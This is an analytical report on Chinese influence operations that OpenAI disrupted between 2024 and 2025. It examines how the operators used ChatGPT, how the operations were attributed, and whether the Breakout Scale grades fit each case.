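# Chinese influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports: Spamouflage and later networks

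## What is Spamouflage, and what did OpenAI find it doing with ChatGPT in 2024?

Spamouflage is a covert influence operation from China. Its operators try to sway public opinion or politics while hiding their involvement. They post in bulk through fake accounts, and have praised the Chinese government and attacked its critics since at least 2018. Some researchers call the same activity DRAGONBRIDGE.

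In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned a small number of ChatGPT accounts associated with Spamouflage. It has since reported several more China-origin networks. A network here is the group of ChatGPT and social media accounts that OpenAI treats as one operation, and "China-origin" means only that people ran it from China. Whether they worked for the Chinese state is usually harder to determine.

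### How OpenAI reports a case

OpenAI published its first reports on influence operations on 30 May 2024. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company announced that it had disrupted five operations in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one that the Israeli company STOIC ran for hire. Ben Nimmo wrote the accompanying full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, had earlier tracked such operations at Graphika, a social media analysis firm, and at Meta. He and Michael Flossman wrote a second report, published in October 2024.

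OpenAI presents every case in the same order. "Actor" covers who OpenAI thinks was behind the accounts, "behavior" covers what they asked ChatGPT to do and where they posted the results, and "content" covers the subjects and messages. OpenAI took these three headings from a Graphika framework and added an assessment of impact at the end. In October it changed "content" to "completions", meaning the text a model returns in answer to a prompt, in all but one case.

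OpenAI's investigators can see what the operators of an influence operation ask ChatGPT and what it answers, which nobody at X or Facebook can. They can't automatically see where the text goes next, so they look for matching posts online and check how people responded. Their evidence about what happened to the text therefore depends on which posts they find. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (Nimmo and Flossman, October 2024) places most use of ChatGPT in the middle of an operation, after the operators had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they posted anything.

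### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI grades impact on a six-step scale that Nimmo devised before joining the company. He set it out in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The lower three steps depend on how many platforms an operation's material spreads across and how many separate communities it reaches. The upper three depend on who picks it up outside social media.

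| Category | How far the material spreads | Example from OpenAI's two 2024 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Bad Grammar, a Russian network that posted comments on Telegram |
| 2 | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Spamouflage |
| 3 | Several communities across several platforms | Stop News, a Russian network whose websites seem to have formed "information partnerships" with a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church |
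| 4 | Out of social media and into the mainstream press | None |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | None |

Nimmo wanted measures that an outside researcher could observe and check from the moment a post went up. Brookings's *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) notes that analysts can use them without measuring any change in the behavior of the people targeted. This makes the scale practical, since researchers almost never have such data, but it also means the low grades need careful reading. As OpenAI applies the scale, an operation that posts on five platforms and finds no readers on any of them is still in Category 2.

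### Spamouflage before ChatGPT

Graphika first described Spamouflage in September 2019, in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019). The researchers started from more than 3.5 million tweets that Twitter had released after removing accounts linked to the Chinese state. Several of those accounts repeatedly shared a YouTube channel named Rumor Shredder, which attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. The researchers searched YouTube, Twitter and Facebook for the channel's videos and found more accounts reposting them between TikTok clips, cat videos and landscape photographs. They named the network Spamouflage because this filler looked like camouflage for the political posts. In June 2019, many of the accounts also began attacking the Hong Kong protesters.

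Much of the network consisted of second-hand accounts. One YouTube channel, under the name Michael Welsh, had more than 796,000 views, almost all of them for episodes of the 1970s British comedy *The Good Life*. The channel stopped posting in 2016, then resumed in June 2019 with a video supporting Hong Kong's extradition law, which got 45 views. Nimmo and colleagues judged the operation hasty, unskilled and low in impact. They did not identify who ran it, and could not tell whether the YouTube accounts belonged to Rumor Shredder's own operators or to unaffiliated supporters.

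Spamouflage mostly continued to reach few people. *Much Ado About 'Somethings'* (2024), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, dates the first change in its reach to the second half of 2020 and links it to the Twitter accounts of Chinese diplomats. Meta later counted only a few reported cases of real influencers amplifying Spamouflage material on Twitter or YouTube.

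Meta's own investigation produced the main attribution (the judgement of who was responsible). In August 2023 the company announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, and a handful of Groups and Instagram accounts. Its *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) traced the operation across more than 50 platforms and forums and described a routine that looked much like office work. Clusters of accounts in different parts of China posted in bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped for lunch and supper, and posted again in the evening. Clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with what looked like a serial number still attached, as though pasted from a numbered list. The Pages had about 560,000 followers, mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, but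 Meta thought the operators had probably bought the Pages with fake followers already in place.

Nimmo, by then at Meta, explained in a Michigan Public report (2023) that researchers had long suspected the various clusters belonged together but could not prove it. Meta had now connected them, and Rosen (2023), in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, wrote that the company could also link the operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta published plenty of evidence for central direction but did not publish its evidence for the police link. Nimmo told reporters that the company could not be too specific about the technical indicators behind that link, according to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*.

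The FBI's link is narrower and comes from a criminal case. In April 2023, US prosecutors unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* alleges that the officers belonged to a Beijing task force, the 912 Special Project Working Group. It also alleges that the group's members created thousands of fake personas to harass dissidents and spread propaganda on topics that ministry headquarters chose, and that the group rewarded officers who ran several personas without the platforms noticing. The defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

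The press release does not name Spamouflage. The link to it comes largely from Nimmo, who confirmed to The Record in August 2023 that the social media activity in the charges was part of that operation. But Jack Stubbs of Graphika told The Record that his firm had found only limited connections in publicly visible material, and that confidence in them was low at that point.

OpenAI's 2024 report relied on others to attribute Spamouflage. It cited Meta for the link to individuals associated with law enforcement and the FBI for the claim that a ministry unit was behind some of the social media activity. OpenAI added no finding of its own about who employed the operators, and it did not explain what tied the banned ChatGPT accounts to Spamouflage. Nimmo co-wrote the 2019 report, spoke for Meta in 2023 and wrote OpenAI's report in 2024. Few people can know the operation better, but his involvement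 means the three companies' accounts of it are not fully independent.

### What the operators did with ChatGPT

The operators worked mainly in Chinese and, to a lesser extent, in English, Japanese and Korean. A few articles also came out in Russian. They aimed at audiences around the world, and especially at the Chinese diaspora and critics of the Chinese government. (OpenAI has also put the case on a page of its own, *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), which carries the date 1 May 2024 even though the report came out on 30 May.)

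Much of the Chinese text the operators generated was fairly standard pro-government material, such as praise for China's cooperation with other countries on law enforcement and criticism of the United States over abuses against Native Americans. Other texts attacked the US government and Microsoft for exposing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The English texts typically attacked prominent critics of Beijing, including the actor and Tibet activist Richard Gere and the dissident Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School. In late 2023 the operators also generated articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. OpenAI found these articles on Medium, Blogspot and the Japanese blogging site Ameblo.

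Much of the operators' use of ChatGPT was for research and clerical tasks rather than writing posts. They asked it for advice on analyzing social media, help with news research, and instructions on applying for developer accounts on social platforms. They also had it summarize large numbers of posts, most of them in Chinese, and judge their sentiment. Some of the summaries covered posts by critics of the Chinese government. This work suggests that the operation was watching its targets as well as writing about them.

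In 2023 the operators also used ChatGPT to debug code for the theme, or visual design, of a WordPress website named revealscum.com. The site published personal information about members of the diaspora who had criticized the Chinese government, along with Chinese-language attacks calling them traitors. Nobody had publicly reported the site before OpenAI did. OpenAI said its models did not generate the site's text, so on the public evidence as of May 2024, ChatGPT only helped make the pages display properly.

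A few requests hinted at who the operators were. One small group of texts, written in Chinese, praised a visit to Uzbekistan by China's Minister of Public Security. OpenAI noted that Spamouflage had no known history with this subject, and that the comments were of interest because the FBI had tied earlier activity to the ministry. One operator researched camera lenses, and another completed what looked like a test assignment for Communist Party members. The Uzbekistan comments fit the FBI's attribution, but anyone with a contract to promote the government might have written them. The apparent Party assignment is also weak evidence of a police link, because tens of millions of Party members have nothing to do with the police.

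### The Cai Xia thread

In April 2024 the operators used ChatGPT to write a series of short English comments criticizing Cai Xia. One account on X posted the first comment and a cluster of other accounts posted the rest as replies, so the thread looked like a small argument that had attracted some interest. All ten replies came from accounts posting the operation's text, and OpenAI's screenshot of the thread showed no likes or reposts.

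The post received ten replies but no authentic engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares or follows from real people outside the network. OpenAI could tell with some confidence that the replies came from the network because ChatGPT had generated both them and the post. X's staff would have had to infer this from the accounts' behavior, and an ordinary reader would have had very little evidence of it.

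Meta had already reported in 2023 that many of the comments under Spamouflage posts came from other Spamouflage accounts trying to make the posts look popular. ChatGPT let the operators write both the posts and the comments more quickly in passable English, but people outside the network still didn't engage with them.

### How much of it was AI, and how far did it go?

OpenAI concluded that AI-generated text "appears to have constituted only a minority" of the network's output. Many of the X and Medium accounts that had posted ChatGPT's text had also posted a larger volume of other material in English and Chinese, which seemed to be the work of people. OpenAI's investigators judged this partly from unidiomatic English, which is a reasonable sign because language models seldom write that way. The manual posts appeared both before and after the AI-generated ones, so the operators had not stopped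 writing their own material when they began using ChatGPT. One account posted ChatGPT's text on 19 April 2024 and, three days later, a post whose wording and image both looked manual.

The estimate is uncertain because it covers only the accounts OpenAI found, and OpenAI can recognize its own models' output far more reliably than a competitor's. Polished text from another company's chatbot could have passed as human writing. OpenAI gave no percentage, and the evidence probably doesn't support anything more precise than "minority."

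OpenAI found that none of the blogs, articles or social media accounts it identified had gained many engagements or followers from real people. For some posts, the only views seem to have come from OpenAI's own investigators. OpenAI graded the operation Category 2 because the operators posted across many platforms and there was no evidence that people outside the network had significantly amplified them. By Nimmo's definitions, Spamouflage ranked above Category 1 because of the number of platforms it used, not because of its audience.

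In 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage's low reach partly to poor quality control. Operators misspelled the names of people they were attacking, put Chinese headlines on English articles, and ran a cartoon that called the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders the "Protection guard". ChatGPT is good at fixing this kind of mistake, and OpenAI saw the operators using it to correct their grammar, but engagement did not increase. OpenAI attributed this to poor distribution. Generated text has to compete with everything real people post, and better sentences do not give a fake account any followers. Because the operators were still posting so much clumsy handmade material alongside the AI text, the case is not a clean test of that explanation, but it is evidence against bad English being the main reason for Spamouflage's low reach.

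Reach is also a poor measure of the harm revealscum.com could do. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but has shown its limits with others. A website that exposes a dissident's personal details may frighten that person, or others thinking of speaking up, even if only a handful of people visit it. A Category 2 grade reflects very little of that kind of harm, and OpenAI's 2024 case contains no other measure of it.

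### SweetSpecter and the October report

OpenAI's second report, published on 9 October 2024, includes a hacking case involving SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that emerged in 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI learned from a tip that the group was emailing OpenAI employees. The senders posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file that would have installed malware giving them control of the computer. OpenAI's investigators then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. Their users had asked about software vulnerabilities, code for sending text messages in bulk, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would get past filters. None of this was an attempt to sway public opinion, and Nimmo and Flossman classified it as a cyber operation.

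*An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) listed eight cases under influence operations and attributed none of them to China. Two came from the United States, including a hoax about a Russian troll, and one each came from Russia, Iran and Rwanda. OpenAI gave no country of origin for the other three: a network that spammed X users with gambling links through an Israeli startup, a set of accounts that attacked the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, and a mostly Vietnamese-language effort apparently aimed at getting independent Vietnamese media taken off Facebook and YouTube. Nothing in the subject matter of these three points to China. But the eight cases were a selection from the more than 20 operations and deceptive networks OpenAI said it had disrupted since the start of the year, so the absence of a Chinese influence case in October does not mean that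 Chinese operators had stopped using ChatGPT.

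## How did a likely Chinese operation place ChatGPT-written articles on Latin American news sites?

On 21 February 2025, OpenAI reported its next China-origin influence operation, which it named Sponsored Discontent, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. The operators used ChatGPT to produce long Spanish-language articles criticizing the United States, and established news sites, mostly in Peru, published them. The same accounts wrote short attacks on Cai Xia, the dissident whom Spamouflage had targeted in 2024. OpenAI described the accounts as "likely" China-origin and noted that the operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours.

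### From a Chinese article to a Peruvian news site

The operators took publicly available Chinese articles and asked ChatGPT to translate them into Spanish and expand them. News sites then ran the results, often on the same day. OpenAI did not identify the Chinese originals, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from state media or how much ChatGPT added.

Almost all the sites credited the articles to one person, whom OpenAI did not name. Some bylines also listed a company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication Co., Ltd., and some described the author as the legal representative of what OpenAI believes to be a Chinese company. OpenAI said this was the first time the company had been linked to deceptive social media activity.

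These bylines are oddly open for a covert operation, since some of them name a Chinese company. On X, the same operators hid behind accounts that posed as Americans and Indians. A reader in Lima could have looked up the company but could not have connected it to those accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, Nimmo told reporters that even OpenAI could not have linked the tweets to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

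The bylines suggest that Jilin Yousen was involved, but they don't establish who was behind the campaign. The company may have run it or placed the articles for a client, and OpenAI did not say which it thought more likely. The only link OpenAI published between Jilin Yousen and the ChatGPT accounts is the company's name in the bylines.

### The evidence of payment

One article on the Peruvian site Wapa was labeled "patrocinado" ("sponsored"). The operators also had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. Together these make it likely that somebody paid for at least one article. OpenAI said only that some of the publications "may have resulted from a financial arrangement."

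Neither piece of evidence shows that the operators paid for the other articles. OpenAI did not name the organization that issued the receipts, give any amounts or match a receipt to an article. Axios wrote that the articles appeared "in some cases as sponsored content," but OpenAI documented the label on only one. The sites may have taken money for others and left the label off. They may also have accepted some as opinion pieces without payment, or received them through an agency without knowing much about the source.

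The public account of the operation still comes largely from OpenAI. Axios quoted Nimmo on the case but included no reply from the newspapers or from Jilin Yousen. The publishers could probably confirm or correct most of it from their invoices.

### Nineteen articles on eight sites

OpenAI listed 19 published articles that matched text the operators had generated. It repeated the list on a separate case page, *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025). Nineteen is a minimum, since the list includes only the articles OpenAI's investigators found.

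| News site | Country | Articles | One of the headlines, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| La República | Peru | 6 | "The silent screams under the yoke of fentanyl" |
| Wapa | Peru | 3 | "The tragic reality of the homelessness problem in the United States" |
| El Popular | Peru | 3 | "The crazy logic of US sanctions against a Palestinian activist" |
| Líbero | Peru | 2 | "The absurd stage of masculinity" |
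| El Universal | Mexico | 2 | "A murderer's luxury: the surgery paid for by taxpayers" |
| Expreso | Ecuador | 1 | "The tragedy of the United States: when the truth is covered up" |
| Extra | Ecuador | 1 | "The problem of food security in American society and its impact on schools" |
| El Plural | Spain | 1 | "The shadow of violence in Brooklyn" |

The 19 articles appeared on eight sites in four countries, but 14 of them ran in Peru, where several of the titles have the same owner. EMIS's *Grupo La Republica Publicaciones S.A. (Peru)*, a company profile updated in October 2024, lists La República, Líbero and El Popular as newspapers of a single firm. Media Ownership Monitor's *Gustavo Adolfo Mohme Seminario* identifies Mohme as the main shareholder, chairman and chief executive of La República. The firm's three newspapers ran 11 of the 19 articles. The other three Peruvian articles appeared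 on Wapa, which EMIS does not mention. If Wapa also belongs to the group, the operators could have placed nearly three-quarters of the articles through one business relationship in Lima.

The choice of outlets also suggests that editors did not pick all of these articles on their merits. The second article in Líbero, a sports newspaper, was about the lack of transparency in election speeches and the manipulation of public opinion. That makes more sense if someone was buying space or sending the same material to every outlet in a media group, though it doesn't prove either.

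### What the articles said, and when

All the articles OpenAI described criticized the United States. Judging by the headlines, seven deal with social problems such as homelessness, fentanyl, violence and a hotel workers' strike. Four attack American foreign policy, including sanctions, support for Israel and aid to Ukraine. Another four concern elections and the conduct of politicians, one is about President Trump's tariffs, and the remaining three are hard to classify. None of the 19 headlines mentions China or any Latin American country.

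OpenAI found that the operators typically took a current news story and presented it as a sign of failed leadership or a failed society. They criticized both main US parties. One headline accused the parties' upper ranks of contempt for democracy, and another called competition in US elections destructive. Because the articles criticized both parties and their Latin American audience could not vote in US elections, the operators more plausibly wanted to make the United States look like a poor model or partner than to help a candidate win.

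The activity was especially heavy before Peru hosted the 2024 meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include China and the United States. The meeting may explain the operators' interest in Peru. Chinese state bodies were openly promoting their media there at the time. Lingua Sinica's *Classic Media China Internacional SAC* describes the November 2024 launch in Lima of a "China Time Slot" and a "China Audio-Visual Exhibition Month", with China's broadcasting regulator and a committee of Peru's Congress among the partners. No public evidence connects those events to Sponsored Discontent.

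American news could also explain the timing. The US presidential election took place the same month, and several of the articles were about American elections or Hurricane Helene, which had struck the United States in September. OpenAI's list gives no publication dates, so readers cannot use it to check whether the articles cluster around APEC or the American news. The articles may be concentrated in Peru because of the summit, or because a publisher there was willing to take them.

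The Peruvian press had published Chinese-supplied content before. *Peru*, Alberro's study for the US organization Freedom House covering 2019 to 2021, found that Peruvian outlets ran pro-Beijing inserts and opinion pieces, and that most of the Chinese state media content was clearly labeled. It found no evidence that Chinese disinformation campaigns reached news consumers in Peru in those years. OpenAI claimed only that it had not previously seen a China-origin influence operation plant long articles in Latin American media to criticize the United States. This case differs from the ordinary inserts in its hidden connection to fake accounts on X and its almost exclusive focus on American failings.

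### The comments about Cai Xia

The operators wrote their attacks on Cai Xia in English and Chinese and also generated images. They usually gave ChatGPT one of her tweets or videos, or a media mention of her, and asked for a response. Some comments questioned her knowledge of Taiwan, the internet, or Chinese literature and history, and others accused her of visa irregularities.

The X accounts that posted this material typically had few followers, and OpenAI saw no evidence of significant authentic engagement with any of it. But these comments, unlike the 2024 thread about Cai Xia, answered things she had said. If the accounts posted them under her own tweets, she may well have seen them, which counts of likes and followers would not show.

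### Does paying for an article count as breaking out?

OpenAI placed Sponsored Discontent in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale, which covers material that reaches the mainstream press. It based the grade on the news sites' "wide readership", but acknowledged that it could not independently determine how much engagement the articles received. A site's overall readership is a poor guide to how many people read a particular article, because any large site has articles that almost nobody opens, and sponsored ones may never appear on the front page.

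The articles may not belong in Category 4. *Assessing the Impact of Influence Operations Through the Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, says the category covers operations that mainstream outlets report uncritically. One of its examples is a 2017 Los Angeles Times article about a backlash against Starbucks, which embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts. A site that sells space for an article hasn't made the same mistake of using an operation's material in its own reporting.

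There is still a reasonable case for the grade. Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact, on the principle that an operation can only affect people who see its content. Someone browsing La República may come across an article whether the newsroom chose it or the sales department was paid to run it. If the article isn't labeled as paid content, the reader has little reason to trust it less than anything else on the site. The operators would then gain some of the newspaper's credibility as well as access to its audience.

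But "breakout" also implies that material has spread beyond the places where its operators put it. OpenAI reported no such spread, whether through other outlets picking up the articles, politicians quoting them or readers sharing them. If paid placement counts, the scale partly measures operators' budgets, because anyone who can afford one sponsored article in a national newspaper can reach Category 4. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of genuine followers, by contrast, stays in Category 1 as long as its posts remain within that community.

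The grade also cannot make up for the missing data on readers. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* notes that the scale measures spread by the number of platforms, not by views or shares. Category 4 fairly describes the kind of outlet the operators got into, but it is not evidence that they fooled journalists or that many people read the articles.

In his essay, Nimmo recommended treating a long campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category, which is more precise for a mixed case like this one. Spamouflage, for example, had a Category 5 moment when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. By this method, the newspaper articles in Sponsored Discontent could keep their Category 4, with a note about payment, and the comments about Cai Xia, which OpenAI reported finding only on X, would be in Category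 1. OpenAI gave the whole operation a single category, which makes the comments look more successful than they were.

### Falsos Amigos: the same method without the newspapers

Later in 2025, Graphika described a network whose operators reworked Chinese material with AI but had to find their own readers. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* (Spanish for "false friends") covers 11 web domains, several with "amigo" in their addresses, and 16 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Threads and X. The ten active sites presented themselves as news outlets and published English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese summaries and translations of English-language stories from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

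Graphika judged that the operators had almost certainly used AI for this. The summaries had a flowery style, many emojis and closing lines addressed to groups such as "young global citizens and business innovators." The source code of four sites mentioned DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, apparently because the operators had used it to make the sites' logos. One prompt left in the code referred to children aged 8 to 16. The sites' articles had the same publication times as the CGTN originals, which suggests an automated process.

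The articles were poorly disguised. Each ended with a "Reference(s)" box linking to the CGTN story, and some of the pictures still had CGTN's logo. Graphika could not attribute the network to a specific actor, but assessed that whoever ran it was very likely in China. All 11 domains had Chinese registration details, and the security certificate for one named a state-owned company that CGTN had helped set up.

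The active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers, and the operators had bought ads, but most of the pages' posts got almost no likes, shares or comments. One page, Actu Méridien, received as many as 2,000 likes on a post soon after its launch in early 2025, but by the last week of April its posts were getting one like each. Graphika suspected that the earlier likes were artificial. The accounts on other platforms had only dozens of followers. Some of their posts appeared near the top of X's search results for certain China-related topics, beside posts from official Chinese accounts, but received almost no engagement.

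Both networks could turn existing Chinese material into passable Spanish with little effort. The operators of Falsos Amigos had to build an audience from nothing and failed, while those behind Sponsored Discontent used newspapers that already had readers. That was probably the better plan, but measuring how much better it worked would require the newspapers' traffic figures.

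## What did the four networks reported in June and October 2025 do, and did anyone respond?

The operators of the next four China-origin networks worked mainly through social media accounts and had to find their own readers. OpenAI did not report any newspaper articles from these networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, covers Sneer Review, VAGue Focus and Uncle Spam. The October update, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers Nine-emdash Line.

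Nimmo told reporters in June that OpenAI had mostly caught that month's operations early, before they reached large audiences of real people. He added that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*. The published figures for Uncle Spam support his account. The figures for Sneer Review are much higher, but OpenAI could not tell how many of the likes and views came from real people.

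### Sneer Review: a game, an activist and USAID

Sneer Review's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. OpenAI found many of these comments on TikTok and X, and less material on Reddit, Facebook and web forums. Typically a "main" account posted first and other accounts in the network replied. The operators often seemed to have created the main account just for that post. Spamouflage's operators had built their 2024 thread about Cai Xia in the same way, but with only ten replies.

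The operators took little care to make their personas convincing. On TikTok, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. On X, most of the commenting accounts had cartoon profile pictures.

OpenAI named the network after its attacks on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese board and video game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game in Chinese, then a long article claiming that it had met a widespread backlash. They posted the article on an online forum. If they posted the comments too, a reader who went looking for the backlash would have found some. (The subtitle of a separate case page, OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025), gives the target as a Taiwanese social media influencer, apparently by mistake.)

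OpenAI reported no sign that any of this hurt the game. On 10 June 2025 the Hong Kong police told the public not to download Reversed Front: Bonfire, a mobile game from the same developer, or to give the developer money. The Hong Kong government's *Police remind public not to download or provide funding to mobile application* accused the game of promoting independence for Taiwan and Hong Kong. No public evidence connects the warning to Sneer Review.

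The developer, ESC Taiwan, said the police action had made millions of people aware of the game, according to Aftermath's *Hong Kong's Removal Of Taiwan-Made Video Game Actually Spread The Game Further* (2025). That may be an overestimate, since the game had only 328 ratings on Google Play that week. Still, a police ban that made international news almost certainly reached more people than some comments and a forum post.

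The operators also attacked Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan. A TikTok account and a Facebook Page in the network posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, and the operators had ChatGPT write hundreds of comments in English and Urdu to make it look as though many people were reacting.

OpenAI counted 220 comments generated with ChatGPT, while the TikTok video displayed 199. From this, OpenAI inferred that AI had produced most of the visible engagement. The two totals don't prove this, because OpenAI did not say how many of the 199 it had matched to ChatGPT's output. But the operators needed to post only 100 of their 220 comments, or about 45 percent, to account for a majority of those displayed.

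Fake comments can still do harm here, because someone who has never heard of Baloch would see a sexual accusation and what looks like a crowd of shocked people.

The third main subject was the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of the American government's foreign aid. The operators wrote comments both praising and condemning it. In some of the approving comments, they argued that the closure was necessary because US tariffs had caused economic hardship, supporting one of President Trump's policies while criticizing another. For one TikTok post about the closure, ChatGPT wrote the channel's name, the video's subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot.

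The operators also used ChatGPT for paperwork, including what appeared to be an internal performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. The review covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, including logging in to each account and checking that it worked. OpenAI found that the network's behavior online closely matched the procedures it described.

OpenAI describes the review as covering the work the operators did, not how many people they persuaded. That may help explain why they put so much effort into replying to themselves, since 199 comments look good in a report to a manager regardless of who wrote them.

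### How many of Sneer Review's likes were real?

OpenAI thought the operation was still at an early stage when it banned the accounts. The network's two Facebook Pages posed as news outlets and had no followers. One of its Reddit posts got 44 upvotes, and Reddit blocked or removed two others. But two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from the network's main X account typically got around 10,000 views. For comparison, typical tweets from an Iranian-linked network in the same report got 150 to 350 views and no likes.

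The likes are weak evidence of an audience because likes can be bought cheaply or automated. While investigating an unrelated scam for the June report, OpenAI found sellers offering 1,000 social media likes for less than $10. At that price, all 25,000 would have cost under $250. In a Chinese hacking case in the same report, a ChatGPT user was working on code to make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on several platforms, including TikTok. OpenAI did not connect that user to Sneer Review, and it had no direct evidence that anyone bought or automated the TikTok likes.

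The operators also posted one of their TikTok videos on Facebook, without adding AI-generated comments there. It got more than 1,000 likes and 21 shares but no comments, an odd mix that OpenAI took as a sign of fake engagement. The lack of comments also suggests that the TikTok version might have drawn very few without the operators' help.

The views on X are harder to explain. The operators could hardly have produced 10,000 views per tweet by looking at their own posts, though they might have bought views. The main account may also have had a large following, though OpenAI did not report one. Follower counts can greatly affect views. In February 2026, OpenAI described a batch of tweets from a likely Russian network that received between 57 and more than 150,000 views each, apparently because some of the accounts had far more followers than others.

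OpenAI placed Sneer Review at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, but only if the figures from X and TikTok were authentic. That would mean real people had liked the videos and seen the tweets, giving the operation an audience on two platforms. Otherwise it belonged in Category 2, because it had only posted in many places.

OpenAI said it would lower the grade if more evidence emerged that most of the likes and views were fake, as most of the comments were. Category 2 already seems the safer grade. OpenAI compared the comments with ChatGPT's output and found signs that the operators had posted them. It had no similar check for the likes and views, so it published no evidence that they came from real people.

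### VAGue Focus: fake firms in search of sources

VAGue Focus's operators seem to have wanted information more than an audience. OpenAI classed the case as a mixture of influence work and social engineering (tricking people into handing over information or access). The operators posed as employees of Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group (VAG).

They publicly presented Focus Lens News as an independent European outlet, but elsewhere in their ChatGPT activity they described it as cover for collecting and analyzing intelligence. VAG's website, in English and Turkish, advertised geopolitical consulting from Turkey. Several supposed Focus Lens journalists also listed VAG in their social media profiles.

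The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write posts and biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. They also used it to translate, from Chinese into English, messages that seemed designed to draw information out of people. The X accounts posted some of these messages as public replies to journalists and researchers. Others read like direct messages, which OpenAI's investigators could not have found by searching the web. The public posts may have served mainly to support this outreach, since a target who looked up a "journalist" would have found a profile with a posting history.

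One set of translated instructions claimed that VAG wanted information about US economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. Other messages offered money for classified documents. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone received or accepted these offers. The operators asked how to send messages in bulk and get past the bot checks on encrypted messaging services. They also asked about hacking tools, but their questions were basic enough to suggest little expertise.

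The operators also used ChatGPT to polish and translate correspondence addressed to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. OpenAI did not name the senator or the nominee, or say which side the correspondence took. Such correspondence could affect policy without reaching a public audience, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent it.

Some of the operators' other text resembled marketing material. In it, they claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to identify influential people online, run fake social media campaigns and recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found activity resembling these claims, but it involved only nine X accounts and one web domain. The operators may have hidden the rest, or they may have exaggerated, as people often do in marketing material.

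The only account with a substantial following was Focus Lens News on X, which had 17,000 followers. Someone created it in November 2014 under a different name and tweeted for three days, after which it was silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this typical of a compromised and repurposed account. Three days of tweeting would not normally attract 17,000 people, so some of the followers may be fake.

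OpenAI put the public part of the operation at the low end of Category 2. Even that seems slightly high, because Category 2 requires several platforms or several communities, and the public activity OpenAI identified was limited to X accounts and a company website.

OpenAI did not grade the private outreach because it had too little evidence. Judging by how the operators used ChatGPT, OpenAI thought they had only limited success in getting targets to reply. The inference is reasonable because people who needed help translating their messages into English would probably have needed help with the replies too. But they could have used another tool for the replies, and "limited" success could still mean that some targets replied.

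Even with better evidence, the Breakout Scale would not be much help in assessing this part of the operation. A single official who accepted $2,000 an hour could be worth more to the operators than thousands of likes, and the arrangement would not be visible on X. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a similar case in which a fake consultancy's operators drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI called that case "virtual targeting" and gave it no Breakout grade.

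### Uncle Spam: both sides of the tariff debate

Uncle Spam's operators wrote about American politics for Americans. They generated comments for and against tariffs and posted them under fake personas on X and Bluesky. They often produced material for opposing sides in the same session. OpenAI concluded that they probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote a particular position. That motive would also fit Sneer Review's contradictory comments about USAID.

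The fake personas were less politically balanced, and most of the focus was on US veterans who opposed the Trump administration. The operators used OpenAI's image generator to make logos for the profiles. One Bluesky account had a "Veterans for Justice" logo. A logo suits a fake account because, unlike a stolen photograph, it can't be traced to a real person.

The operators also asked ChatGPT when to post to get the most engagement. Meta had noted in 2022 that the same operation usually posted during the Chinese working day, when many Americans were asleep, so the operators may have been trying to correct their timing.

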